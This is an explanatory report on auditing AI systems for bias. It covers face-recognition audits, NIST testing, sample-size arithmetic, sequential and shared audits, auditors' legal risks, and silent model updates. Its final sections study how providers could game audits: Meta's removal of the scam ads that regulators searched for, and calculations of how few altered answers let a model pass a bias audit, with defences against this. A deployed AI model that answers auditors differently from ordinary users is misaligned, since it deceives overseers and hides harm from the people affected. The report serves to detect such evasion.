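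A better experiment would test many companies on several tasks, publish the results for a randomly chosen half of the companies, and then test all of them again. It would need only black-box access, but the researchers would have to keep quiet for months about faults they had found in the other half.

Auditors also can't learn from queries how a company made its repairs. Microsoft, IBM and Kairos all emphasised training data in their announcements but did not publish exactly what they had changed. IBM later released a collection of a million face images to help researchers study diversity. Raji and colleagues point out that the images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and that neither the uploaders nor the people pictured had agreed to this use. Efforts to reduce an error-rate gap can therefore harm people's privacy in ways the audit does not measure.

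### Products that companies withdrew

Companies later withdrew some of the repaired classifiers. In June 2020, after widespread protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM shut down its service and left the face recognition business, so outsiders can no longer check whether it reduced its 17% error rate any further. Microsoft kept its service but announced in June 2022 that it would retire some features, including those that inferred gender, age and emotion.

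Other decisions limited who could use the products but left the gender classifier in place. In 2020 Amazon paused police use of its face recognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until Congress regulated the technology.

It is unclear how far the audits caused these withdrawals. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted organisations to abandon, 24 of which had been abandoned. They caution that public sources may omit other reasons for such decisions, such as shareholder pressure or poor financial prospects. In IBM's case, the audits, the protests and commercial considerations could all have played a part.

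### What NIST can test, and what it finds

Developers submit their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on its own computers. This is still black-box access, because NIST does not inspect the models' weights, but it has several advantages over querying an API. The photographs stay with NIST, so a developer cannot study the test or adjust its answers. The algorithm does not change during testing, and NIST can run as many comparisons as its computers allow.

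NIST also sees the similarity scores and sets the threshold itself. *FRTE Demographics* explains that, in tests of false matches between pairs of photographs, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. It can then compare how each group fares across developers' algorithms at the same overall false match rate. Buolamwini and Gebru could not do this in 2017 with services that returned only a label.

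NIST tests what developers choose to submit, which it describes as prototypes, and a customer may be using something else. Amazon said in 2019 that Rekognition could not be downloaded for such testing because it ran on a large cloud system whose parts could not be tested separately under realistic conditions. An API audit lacks NIST's control over the test, but it examines the service that customers can buy. Customers may also be using old versions. In slides from 2026, the NIST scientist Patrick Grother shows large gains in accuracy over the years but lists the continued use of legacy algorithms as a risk.

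NIST's December 2019 study of demographic differences covered 189 face recognition algorithms. When the algorithms compared pairs of photographs, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In searches of 1.6 million US mugshots, African-American women had higher rates of false matches. Some algorithms did not show this pattern, and the most equitable were also among the most accurate (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*).

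Large differences remain. NIST's December 2025 slides describe software searching for a person in a gallery of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs. In one highlighted example, among women who were not in the gallery, the software wrongly matched East Asians about 200 times as often as East Europeans. In another, the rate for West African women was 19 times the rate for East European women. In a third, the ratio was no more than 3, so a large gap is not inevitable.

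NIST warns that these figures depend on how many people from each group are in the gallery, since a larger group offers more chances for a false match. Group size can explain only a small part of the differences. The gallery contained about three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which cannot account for a 200-fold gap. It contained fewer than half as many West African women as East European women, which should have made false matches less common for West African women. NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, so its groups do not exactly match those in the 2019 study or in Gender Shades.

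Better photography would help only when software fails to match two pictures of the same person. NIST explains that bad lighting or a poorly angled camera often causes this error. False matches between different people also occur in excellent photographs, and one possible cause is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group.

*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that different developers had moved to the top of the rankings in the most recent results, but the differences between demographic groups persisted. In October, NIST began requiring new entrants to reach a minimum accuracy at comparing pairs of photographs before it would test them on searches, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026).

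In 2019, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of 29 points in age estimation. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that errors and demographic differences are both shrinking among the newest algorithms that developers submit to NIST, but this does not show whether Microsoft or Amazon closed its own gap. Gender classification has no comparable running record. NIST published a report on it in 2015 but does not include it in its list of current evaluations.

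## How many queries does an audit need, and who is allowed to send them?

The number of queries an audit needs depends mainly on the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect. A few hundred may reveal a gap of ten percentage points, but a one-point gap can take tens of thousands. Paying for that many queries is often easy, but getting permission to send them, or a labelled set of inputs, can be much harder.

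### The margin of error around one rate

Gender Shades found that IBM's service mislabelled 34.7% of the roughly 271 darker-skinned women in its benchmark. Another 271 portraits of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure.

To estimate how different, count each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0. If the true error rate is p, each count has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent counts has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error. In about 95 of 100 samples, the measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one:

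margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.347 × 0.653/271) ≈ 0.057

The margin is therefore plus or minus 5.7 points, which puts the true rate between about 29% and 40%. IBM's error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.3%, so chance cannot explain the gap. The older benchmark, IJB-A, included only 22 darker-skinned women, which would have made the margin about 20 points. Because n is under a square root, an auditor needs four times as many inputs to halve the margin.

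The formula doesn't work when there are no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. A rough upper limit for the true error rate in that case is 3/n. IBM's service made no errors on about 27 lighter-skinned South African women, so its true error rate for that group could be as high as about 11%.

These margins cover only chance variation among similar inputs. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) advises auditors to define the target population first, the people the system will judge. If an auditor can't sample from that population at random, the conclusions apply only to the population the auditor did sample. For example, adding more portraits of politicians would narrow the margin but wouldn't show whether the result holds for job applicants.

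### How many inputs it takes to detect a gap

Singh and colleagues give a formula for comparing two groups. For groups of equal size, it becomes:

inputs per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] ÷ gap²

Here p_A and p_B are the two selection rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, so a system with no gap has a 5% chance of failing the test. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so a gap of the chosen size has an 80% chance of being noticed. With selection rates near 50%, the formula gives:

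| Gap to detect | Inputs per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |

If the law or the auditor tolerates some disparity, the test has to show that the gap exceeds the tolerance. Only the excess then counts as the gap in the formula, so showing that a true 10-point gap is larger than 5 points takes about as many inputs as detecting a 5-point gap.

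Auditing an employer against the four-fifths rule takes more inputs when the employer is selective. Selection rates of 50% and 40% have an impact ratio of 0.8, and an auditor needs about 385 inputs per group to detect the difference. Rates of 5% and 4% have the same ratio, but the auditor needs about 6,700 per group because the gap is only one percentage point.

The number of queries also depends on the fairness measure. A gap in true positive rates is calculated only from qualified people, so queries about anyone else don't help estimate it. In Singh and colleagues' income-prediction example, this measure needed about 1.6 times as many samples as demographic parity.

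The most efficient way to split queries between groups is in proportion to each group's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), which does not always mean an equal split. For IBM's service, an auditor comparing darker-skinned women with lighter-skinned men should have used nearly nine-tenths of the queries on the women, because the results for the men hardly varied. Auditors rarely know these standard deviations in advance, but they can estimate them with a small pilot.

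### Why paired tests can need fewer queries

A paired test scores the same résumé under two names and compares the results. A strong résumé tends to score well under either name, so much of the variation between résumés cancels out. If the scores under each name have variance σ² and correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), compared with 2σ² for unrelated résumés. At a correlation of 0.9, the auditor needs only a tenth as many inputs for the same precision.

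For yes-or-no decisions, the number of queries saved by pairing depends on how often the name changes the answer. Suppose a screener passes 11% of résumés only under name A and 1% only under name B. The gap in pass rates is 10 points, and the variance of the difference within pairs is 0.12 − 0.10² = 0.11. The auditor needs about 86 pairs, or 172 queries, instead of about 780 queries without pairing.

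Researchers use the same arithmetic to compare two language models on a shared set of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) works through an example in which pairing cuts the variance by a third. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general because it requires nothing extra. Pairing helps less when a model's answers vary a lot from run to run, because the two answers in a pair are then less correlated.

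### What multiplies the total

An auditor who wants a separate result for every combination of job and prompt wording needs a full sample for each. Without pairing, testing 390 résumés for each of four groups, across 20 jobs and five prompts, takes 156,000 queries, or 468,000 if each query is run three times. An auditor who wants only the average gap can spread a smaller sample over the jobs and prompts, but may miss a bias that affects only one job, or one that favors a group in one job and disfavors it in another.

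*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes two large recent audits, one with 750,000 prompts and another, by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million. Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways, and that the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. A huge sample with a single kind of cue can therefore give a precise estimate of bias that another cue would contradict.

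Repeated runs on the same résumé add less information than the same number of runs on different résumés. Ten answers about one résumé show how much the model's answers vary, but not how it treats other résumés. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small. If answers about the same résumé have a correlation of 0.8, 1,000 answers from ten runs on each of 100 résumés carry about as much information as 122 independent answers.

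Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. If a model has no bias, 36 independent tests at the 5% level have an 84% chance of producing at least one "significant" gap. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 36 tests at 80% power, that roughly doubles the sample each test needs.

### Why finding no gap is weaker evidence

An auditor needs only one disparity that chance does not explain to show that a disparity exists, but no finite test can show that a system has none, because the auditor would have to rule one out for every kind of input.

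Even on the inputs tested, "no significant gap" may just mean that the sample was too small. If an auditor sends 390 résumés per group and exactly half of each group passes, the 95% margin of error on the difference is still about 7 points, so the result is compatible with a 7-point gap in either direction. A test with 80% power also misses one in five gaps of the size it was designed to detect.

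Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how to report a null result properly. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, and they then worked out which effects their data could exclude. They could rule out an effect as large as one published in earlier research when models rated applications in any of the three fields or ranked job applicants. When models ranked loan applicants or patients, the test was not sensitive enough to rule out an effect that large.

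Some of their tests could hardly have detected bias. When the models compared two applications that were identical except for one detail, the result was always a tie, whether that detail was race or a hobby. A tie between applicants of different races is therefore weak evidence that race would not affect the model's choice when the applications also differ in other ways.

An auditor who wants to certify a system as fair should reverse the burden of proof, as Singh and colleagues suggest for internal audits. The auditor starts by assuming that the gap exceeds the tolerance, and clears the system only if the data contradict this assumption. A small sample then leads to no certificate instead of a clean result.

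### Choosing the most informative inputs

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method that tries to use fewer queries by choosing them carefully. BAFA estimates a ranking gap, which is the difference between groups in how often the system scores a random correct case above a random incorrect one. The system must return numerical scores, and the auditor needs a large pool of texts for which they already know each person's group and the right answer.

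The auditor first queries the system on a few texts from each group, then trains two small "surrogate" models that both closely reproduce the scores seen so far. One is trained to make the ranking gap across the whole pool as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between these two values. The auditor then queries the system on the 16 texts where the surrogates disagree most, retrains both surrogates, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

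| Queries until the average error fell below the target | BAFA | Stratified random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech model with injected bias, error below 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Same model, error below 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judging biographies, error below 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Same model, error below 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the top row comes from a model that the researchers deliberately made very biased. The roughly fivefold saving for GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, is a better guide to real audits. The bottom row means little because the true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who sent no queries and guessed zero would have been within 0.05.

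Knowing when to stop querying is also hard. Hartmann and colleagues could count the queries needed because they knew the true gap, but a real auditor would have to rely on the range between the surrogates. For GPT-4.1-mini, that range contained the true gap only 33% of the time with the version of BAFA in the table, and 37% with another version. The misses averaged only about 0.01, but Hartmann and colleagues caution against treating the range as a guarantee when the surrogate differs greatly from the audited model.

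### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

An auditor can also send queries one at a time and stop early, but an ordinary significance test is not valid for this. An auditor who tests at the 5% level after every query and stops at the first "significant" result will wrongly flag far more than 5% of unbiased systems.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, use a rule designed for repeated checking, with a tolerance of 5 points. After each answer, they compare how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance and a gap within it. They declare a violation if a gap above the tolerance fits 16 times better, and they declare the system compliant if a gap within it fits about five times better. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the pool runs out, the audit is inconclusive.

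They tested the method on income-prediction models they had trained themselves. When the gap in selection rates was about 17 points, the audit took 191 to 215 queries on average and was right every time. At about 9 points, it took around 2,350 to 2,410 queries, and 25% to 30% of runs ended without a verdict. When the gap was in true positive rates and was about 8 points, 70% to 80% of runs were inconclusive. The method therefore saves the most queries when the bias is large. Its thresholds give no exact guarantees about error rates, and it wrongly flagged one compliant model in 10% of runs.

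Other sequential methods do control false alarms exactly. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) describes one based on betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each result before seeing it. If there is no gap, the bets make no money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor looks. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence of a gap at the 5% level.

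With ten groups, the standard correction raises the target to $200 for any one group. Bharti and colleagues show that combining the winnings across groups can be much faster when many groups are affected, but it offers little advantage when only one or two are. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies related mathematics to audits in which earlier answers guide later questions.

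### Sharing queries between auditors

One answer can serve several audits, since every applicant has both a sex and a race. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) simulated two auditors who each studied a different trait. Sharing their queries and answers reduced their average error by 17.4% to 24.6%. Since error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, each auditor would need roughly 50% to 75% more queries to get the same reduction alone.

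More planning did not always help. When five auditors agreed in advance to sample every combination of traits equally, they used too many queries on rare combinations, and on one dataset their accuracy suffered. The simulations used labels from existing datasets instead of a real model's answers, and the theory assumes that the traits are unrelated.

Hospitals and employers often can't share the records they would use as queries. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), auditors therefore exchange only four counts: how many people they tested from each of two groups, and how many in each group got a positive decision. Adding up these counts gives the same gap between the groups as pooling all the records.

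A dishonest participant could invent counts to make the model look fair. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors and a single exchange of counts, two dishonest ones were enough to do this. Biswas and colleagues spread the audit over many rounds and give less weight to auditors whose new counts don't fit their own earlier ones. In tests with biographies, this cut the average error by 78% compared with no defence. They report no saving in queries. They also assume that someone vets the auditors beforehand and that the company answers their queries like any others, which the next section examines.

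### What the queries cost

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a word or piece of a word. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1-mini in April 2025 at $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. The table below assumes 1,000 tokens of input and a 10-token answer. The "expensive model" is a hypothetical one that costs ten times as much per token and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers.

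| Audit | Queries | GPT-4.1-mini at launch price | Expensive model | Time at 500 queries a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-point gap, two groups | 780 | $0.30 | $28 | 2 minutes |
| 1-point gap, two groups | 78,000 | $32 | $2,800 | 2.6 hours |
| Four groups, 20 jobs, five prompts, three runs | 468,000 | $195 | $17,000 | 16 hours |
| As many prompts as Tonneau and colleagues | 14.8 million | $6,200 | $535,000 | 21 days |

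Cost is hardly an obstacle to a simple test of a cheap model, and methods that reduce the number of queries may not save money. BAFA avoided about 1,400 queries to GPT-4.1-mini, which would have cost roughly a dollar at these prices. But its calculations took about 17 seconds per query on a graphics processor, or more than an hour and a half for 340 queries. Such methods make more sense when queries are expensive or a company limits how many it will answer.

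Labelled data can cost far more than the queries. BAFA's pools held about 50,000 texts each. If three people each spent 30 seconds on every text, labelling a new pool of that size would take 1,250 hours of work. Paired tests avoid this labelling. Hartmann and colleagues also point to European data protection law, which requires auditors to use no more personal data than necessary.

Companies can also make an audit harder by returning less information. BAFA could not have worked on two of the three services that Buolamwini and Gebru tested, because those two returned only a label. In one of Pitsiorlas and colleagues' tests, access to raw scores cut the average number of queries from 2,349 to 708. However, that audit tested for a gap in the scores, which can differ from the gap in final decisions. In audits of true positive rates, raw scores often made the results less conclusive.

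### Terms of service and suspended accounts

A company's terms of service can forbid the methods an audit needs. Job sites commonly ban false profiles, which rules out tests with fictitious applicants. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users banned using programs to extract output, so a researcher could not automate a test of the ChatGPT app without breaking the terms. Paying for the API avoids that ban, but the API is a different product from the app.

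The usual penalty is losing the account, which can end a study without the company having to win a lawsuit. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts through a browser extension installed by volunteers. Facebook said the researchers had broken its rules on scraping (automated data collection).

### Is it a crime to break the terms?

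The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms might violate the Act. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, wanted to create fictitious accounts on job sites to test for discrimination. In March 2020, a federal court in Washington, D.C. ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that violating a public website's terms does not by itself breach the Act. It dismissed their case as moot because their planned research was not a crime.

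This was a trial court's decision, so other courts need not follow it. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to search. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but it did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or contracts can too.

In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Bias testing doesn't clearly qualify as security research, but the department also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites in violation of their terms is not enough for federal charges. A later administration can change that policy, and it does not stop private companies from suing.

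Researchers who continue an audit after a company has expressly told them to stop face greater legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. An auditor who opens a new account to get around a ban could face a similar claim.

Breach of contract is a separate risk. In 2022, an appeals court ruled that the data company hiQ probably did not violate the Act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

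### Proposals to protect researchers

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. AI companies would offer a legal safe harbour by promising not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. They would also offer a technical safe harbour by not suspending these testers' accounts. A bias auditor may need the technical protection more, since suspending an account is quicker and cheaper for a company than suing.

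It is hard to tell researchers from people who only claim to be researchers, so a blanket exemption would also help someone trying to extract dangerous information from a model. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting independent bodies such as universities vet applicants, or giving suspended users a fair appeal. Vetting would protect established academics better than it would protect journalists or people testing a system that had rejected them.

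Researchers also sought an exemption from the US copyright law that restricts bypassing technical locks on software. In October 2024, the Library of Congress refused to grant one for research into bias and other flaws in generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

By 2026 the proposals had moved towards standard promises that companies can adopt. In January, HackerOne, a firm that runs programmes paying people to report security flaws, published a safe-harbour statement for good-faith AI research. It protects researchers only from companies that adopt it. A promise from a language model's developer would not bind a job site or employer that had used the model to build a résumé screener.

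## Are the answers an auditor gets the ones ordinary users get?

Auditors don't always get the same answers as ordinary users, and outsiders usually can't check whether they do. The company may have changed the model since the audit, may run a different version for other customers, or may treat the auditor differently on purpose. A statistical test can show that two sets of answers differ, but not which of these caused the difference.

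### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

Many of the model names an auditor can use in an API are aliases, which the company points to newer versions over time. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pointed the name "deepseek-chat" to ten documented releases in nineteen months (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026, *Silent Updates*). An auditor who tested "deepseek-chat" in the first month and published in the last would have described a model that no longer had that name.

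Companies can also edit a model's system prompt (standing instructions it receives before the user's message), adjust the filters that block some answers, or route requests to a different model, all under the same name. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X in three incidents. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). An auditor who queried Grok through the API would probably have missed these changes.

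Two customers can get different answers on the same day. Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API does not. Seven of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined ran both an API and a consumer chatbot, and none disclosed exactly which model version the chatbot used. Faults can also affect only some users. Bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

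Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most probable token, but the probabilities vary slightly with the hardware and with the other requests the computer is processing at the same time.

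Giving researchers special access does not guarantee that they see what ordinary users see. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. It also cites research showing that data from TikTok's interface for researchers did not always reflect what users saw.

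Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's own test results apply to the product in use. Seven of the nine developers Abraham and Bucknall examined publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model now answering queries is the one in the report. The models may be the same, but outsiders have to take the company's word for it. This gap is technically avoidable. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can record the code and query the same version later.

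### How a statistical test detects a change

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two piles of text. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to two services, or to one service on two dates. If the same model wrote both piles, two answers from different piles should be about as similar as two from the same pile. The test measures the difference:

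distance = average similarity within pile 1 + average similarity within pile 2 − 2 × average similarity between piles

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Suppose that two answers to the same prompt match at an average of 12 of 50 positions when they come from the same pile, but at only 9 when they come from different piles. The distance between the piles is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To find out whether chance could produce a distance this large, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new piles and recalculates the distance, repeating this many times. If only one random split in 100 gives a distance of 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

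Gao and colleagues tried this test on models they had altered, for example by storing the weights less precisely to save memory. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77%, so it would miss a typical change almost a quarter of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than $1.

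That comparison was possible because anyone can download Llama. Nobody outside the company has a reference copy of a closed model, so an auditor can only compare the service's answers with its past answers or with those from another provider that claims to run the same model.

Other tests compare different features of the output. *You've Changed* (2025) scores each text on psycholinguistic features and uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the whole distribution of scores instead of just the average. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 method uses the probabilities behind a single token, which makes it much cheaper. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the services they could reach returned those probabilities.

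The team monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or nearly one per service per year of monitoring. None were in OpenAI's 19 services. The team could not confirm that the changes were real. When it asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

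The 2026 method needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied, so even a tiny change to the model can change which one it produces. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 monitored services changed. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the host had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. The monitored services were cheap, averaging $0.38 per million input tokens, so the rate may differ for the most capable models. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of prompts for every model, with a sequential test that allows continuous checking.

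These tests can react to a single step of extra training or to new hardware, neither of which necessarily changes the gap between groups. Detecting a change is a reason to repeat the bias audit, but it isn't evidence that the bias has changed. If the tests find no change, that is only weak evidence that the bias is the same, because a service's answers to a one-letter prompt can stay steady while its answers about résumés change. Comparing an API's current answers with its past ones also cannot show whether the API matches the company's app.

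An auditor can reduce the problem by using a dated version of the model where one exists, saving every answer with its date, and rerunning a random sample of the audit set at the end. Contracts may hinder independent checks, since six of the nine developers Abraham and Bucknall covered have terms that ban benchmarking or could be read as banning it.

### Meta and the Japanese regulators

None of the changes above depends on who is asking. Treating investigators differently from ordinary users is a separate problem. Reuters documented a case of this in December 2025 (also carried by Carrier Management, 2025), but it involved scam advertisements, not bias or a model's answers.

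Meta's Ad Library lets anyone search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators were upset about a flood of scam advertisements, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. According to internal documents quoted in *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), republished by Interaksyon, Meta realised that regulators were using library searches as a "simple test" of how well it tackled scams.

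Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. They wrote that they wanted to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and then none for four days. A prominent legislator said fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the requirement. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries.

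Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said this was not misleading, because the company had removed the advertisements for everyone and fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platform. Stone is right that Meta did not hide advertisements from regulators while still showing them to users. But the searches had been useful because they indicated how common scams were in general. Once Meta had removed the scams those searches found, a clean result no longer showed how many remained under other keywords. Stone also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year, which would be better evidence of a general improvement, but the figure is Meta's own.

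AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken EU law in how it handled scam ads. The Commission had found millions of these ads. Meta rejects the finding, which does not concern the library searches.

### Two altered answers in 400

Godinot and colleagues use the Meta case to motivate a mathematical question: how many answers would a company have to alter to pass a bias audit it should fail? They do not present evidence that any company has done this. For an audit of the demographic parity gap, the minimum is:

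altered answers = (true gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group

The result is rounded up. The "true gap" is the one the auditor would have measured on the same inputs without interference. In a balanced audit of 400 queries, each group has 200 people, so one altered answer moves a group's selection rate by half a percentage point. Two altered answers can reduce the measured gap by one point, for example from 6 points to a permitted 5. If the smaller group had 40 people, one altered answer could hide as much as 2.5 points.

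One point is well within sampling error for 400 queries, so two altered answers matter only when the result is close to the limit. Hiding ten points would take 20 altered answers. In a larger balanced audit, more answers would have to be altered, but the share would still be 0.5% of all answers for each point hidden.

An auditor can include check queries, whose answers are already known, and see whether any come back changed. Godinot and colleagues give the chance that at least one does:

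chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

If the company alters m of the n answers in an audit set, the chance that k check queries detect it is 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k, where q is the chance that a check query looks like any other query to the company. Suppose the auditor includes 50 check queries among 400 and q is 0.8. The chance of detection is about 18% if the company alters two answers and about 87% if it alters 20. Check queries are therefore likely to reveal that many answers were altered, but they often miss changes to only a few.

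The formula assumes that the auditor knows what the deployed model would have answered, even when that answer is wrong. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the answers from human labellers or from the company's public API. But a model that disagrees with a human label may be wrong rather than tampered with, and an API's answers vary. If a model changes 2% of its answers when asked again, 50 check queries will produce one mismatch on average without any tampering. The auditor therefore has to measure this variation first, and should not treat a single mismatch as proof of tampering.

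### Defences and what they assume

| Defence | Main assumption | Must the company take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Check queries | The auditor knows what the deployed model would answer | No |
| Prior knowledge | The company does not know exactly what the auditor knows | No |
| Comparison with ordinary users | Users and auditor send comparable inputs to the same version | No |
| Hidden audit set | The larger set resembles real use | Yes, by agreement or by order |
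| Cryptographic proof | The proof covers the answers users get | Yes, by agreement or by order |
| Secure hardware | The hardware's maker is trustworthy | Yes, by agreement or by order |

An auditor with labelled data has some idea of how an unmanipulated model should behave. If a model selects groups at equal rates but is wrong far more often than expected, the auditor has reason to investigate. Godinot and colleagues cite 2025 research by Jade Garcia Bourrée and others showing that auditors can use such prior knowledge to detect manipulation. It will probably help less with résumés, where there is rarely an agreed right answer.

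Biswas and colleagues assume that a company answers their auditors like anyone else, because the auditors' private queries look like normal traffic. An auditor could test this by asking volunteers to submit the same inputs from their own accounts. If the volunteers returned all 400 answers and 2% differed from the auditor's for innocent reasons, the auditor would expect about eight mismatches. Two altered answers would be hard to distinguish from these, but 20 would stand out. The auditor should also compare the gap between groups in its own answers with the gap in the volunteers', because innocent mismatches should not consistently favour one group. The test needs no permission from the company, though volunteers could lose their accounts, as the researchers who studied Facebook's political advertisements did.

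Godinot and colleagues propose a way to hide from the company which answers an auditor checks. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate inputs. The company answers all of them and commits to its answers with a digest, a short code that lets the auditor detect later changes. The auditor then picks a random sample and retrieves those answers through private information retrieval, an encryption method that keeps the selection secret from the company. The auditor sees only the sampled answers, so the company reveals no more than in an ordinary audit. Each retrieval takes about a millisecond from a small database and less than four seconds from one of eight gigabytes.

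The company can no longer concentrate its changes on the audit set. Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for models they had trained. They assumed that the company wanted to hide half of the gap, that the auditor had 50 check queries, and that the candidate set was twice the size of the audit set.

| Dataset and groups compared | Altered answers: ordinary audit | Altered answers: hidden set | Chance of detection: ordinary audit | Chance of detection: hidden set |
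|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection depends on the share of answers altered, and making four times as many alterations in a set twice as large only doubles that share. The share rises because, in the calculation, the company erases the whole gap instead of half, to be safe whichever sample the auditor draws. The theorem behind these figures gives a number of alterations that is enough to pass reliably, but fewer might also work, so the real benefit may be smaller. In the hate-speech example, where the gap was under one point and the smallest group made up only 8% of the inputs, the auditor would almost certainly miss the alterations either way.

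The method also can't guarantee that the deployed model produced the answers, because a company could still alter them across the whole candidate set. Godinot and colleagues assume that a regulator can impose the procedure, but whether it can depends on its legal powers.

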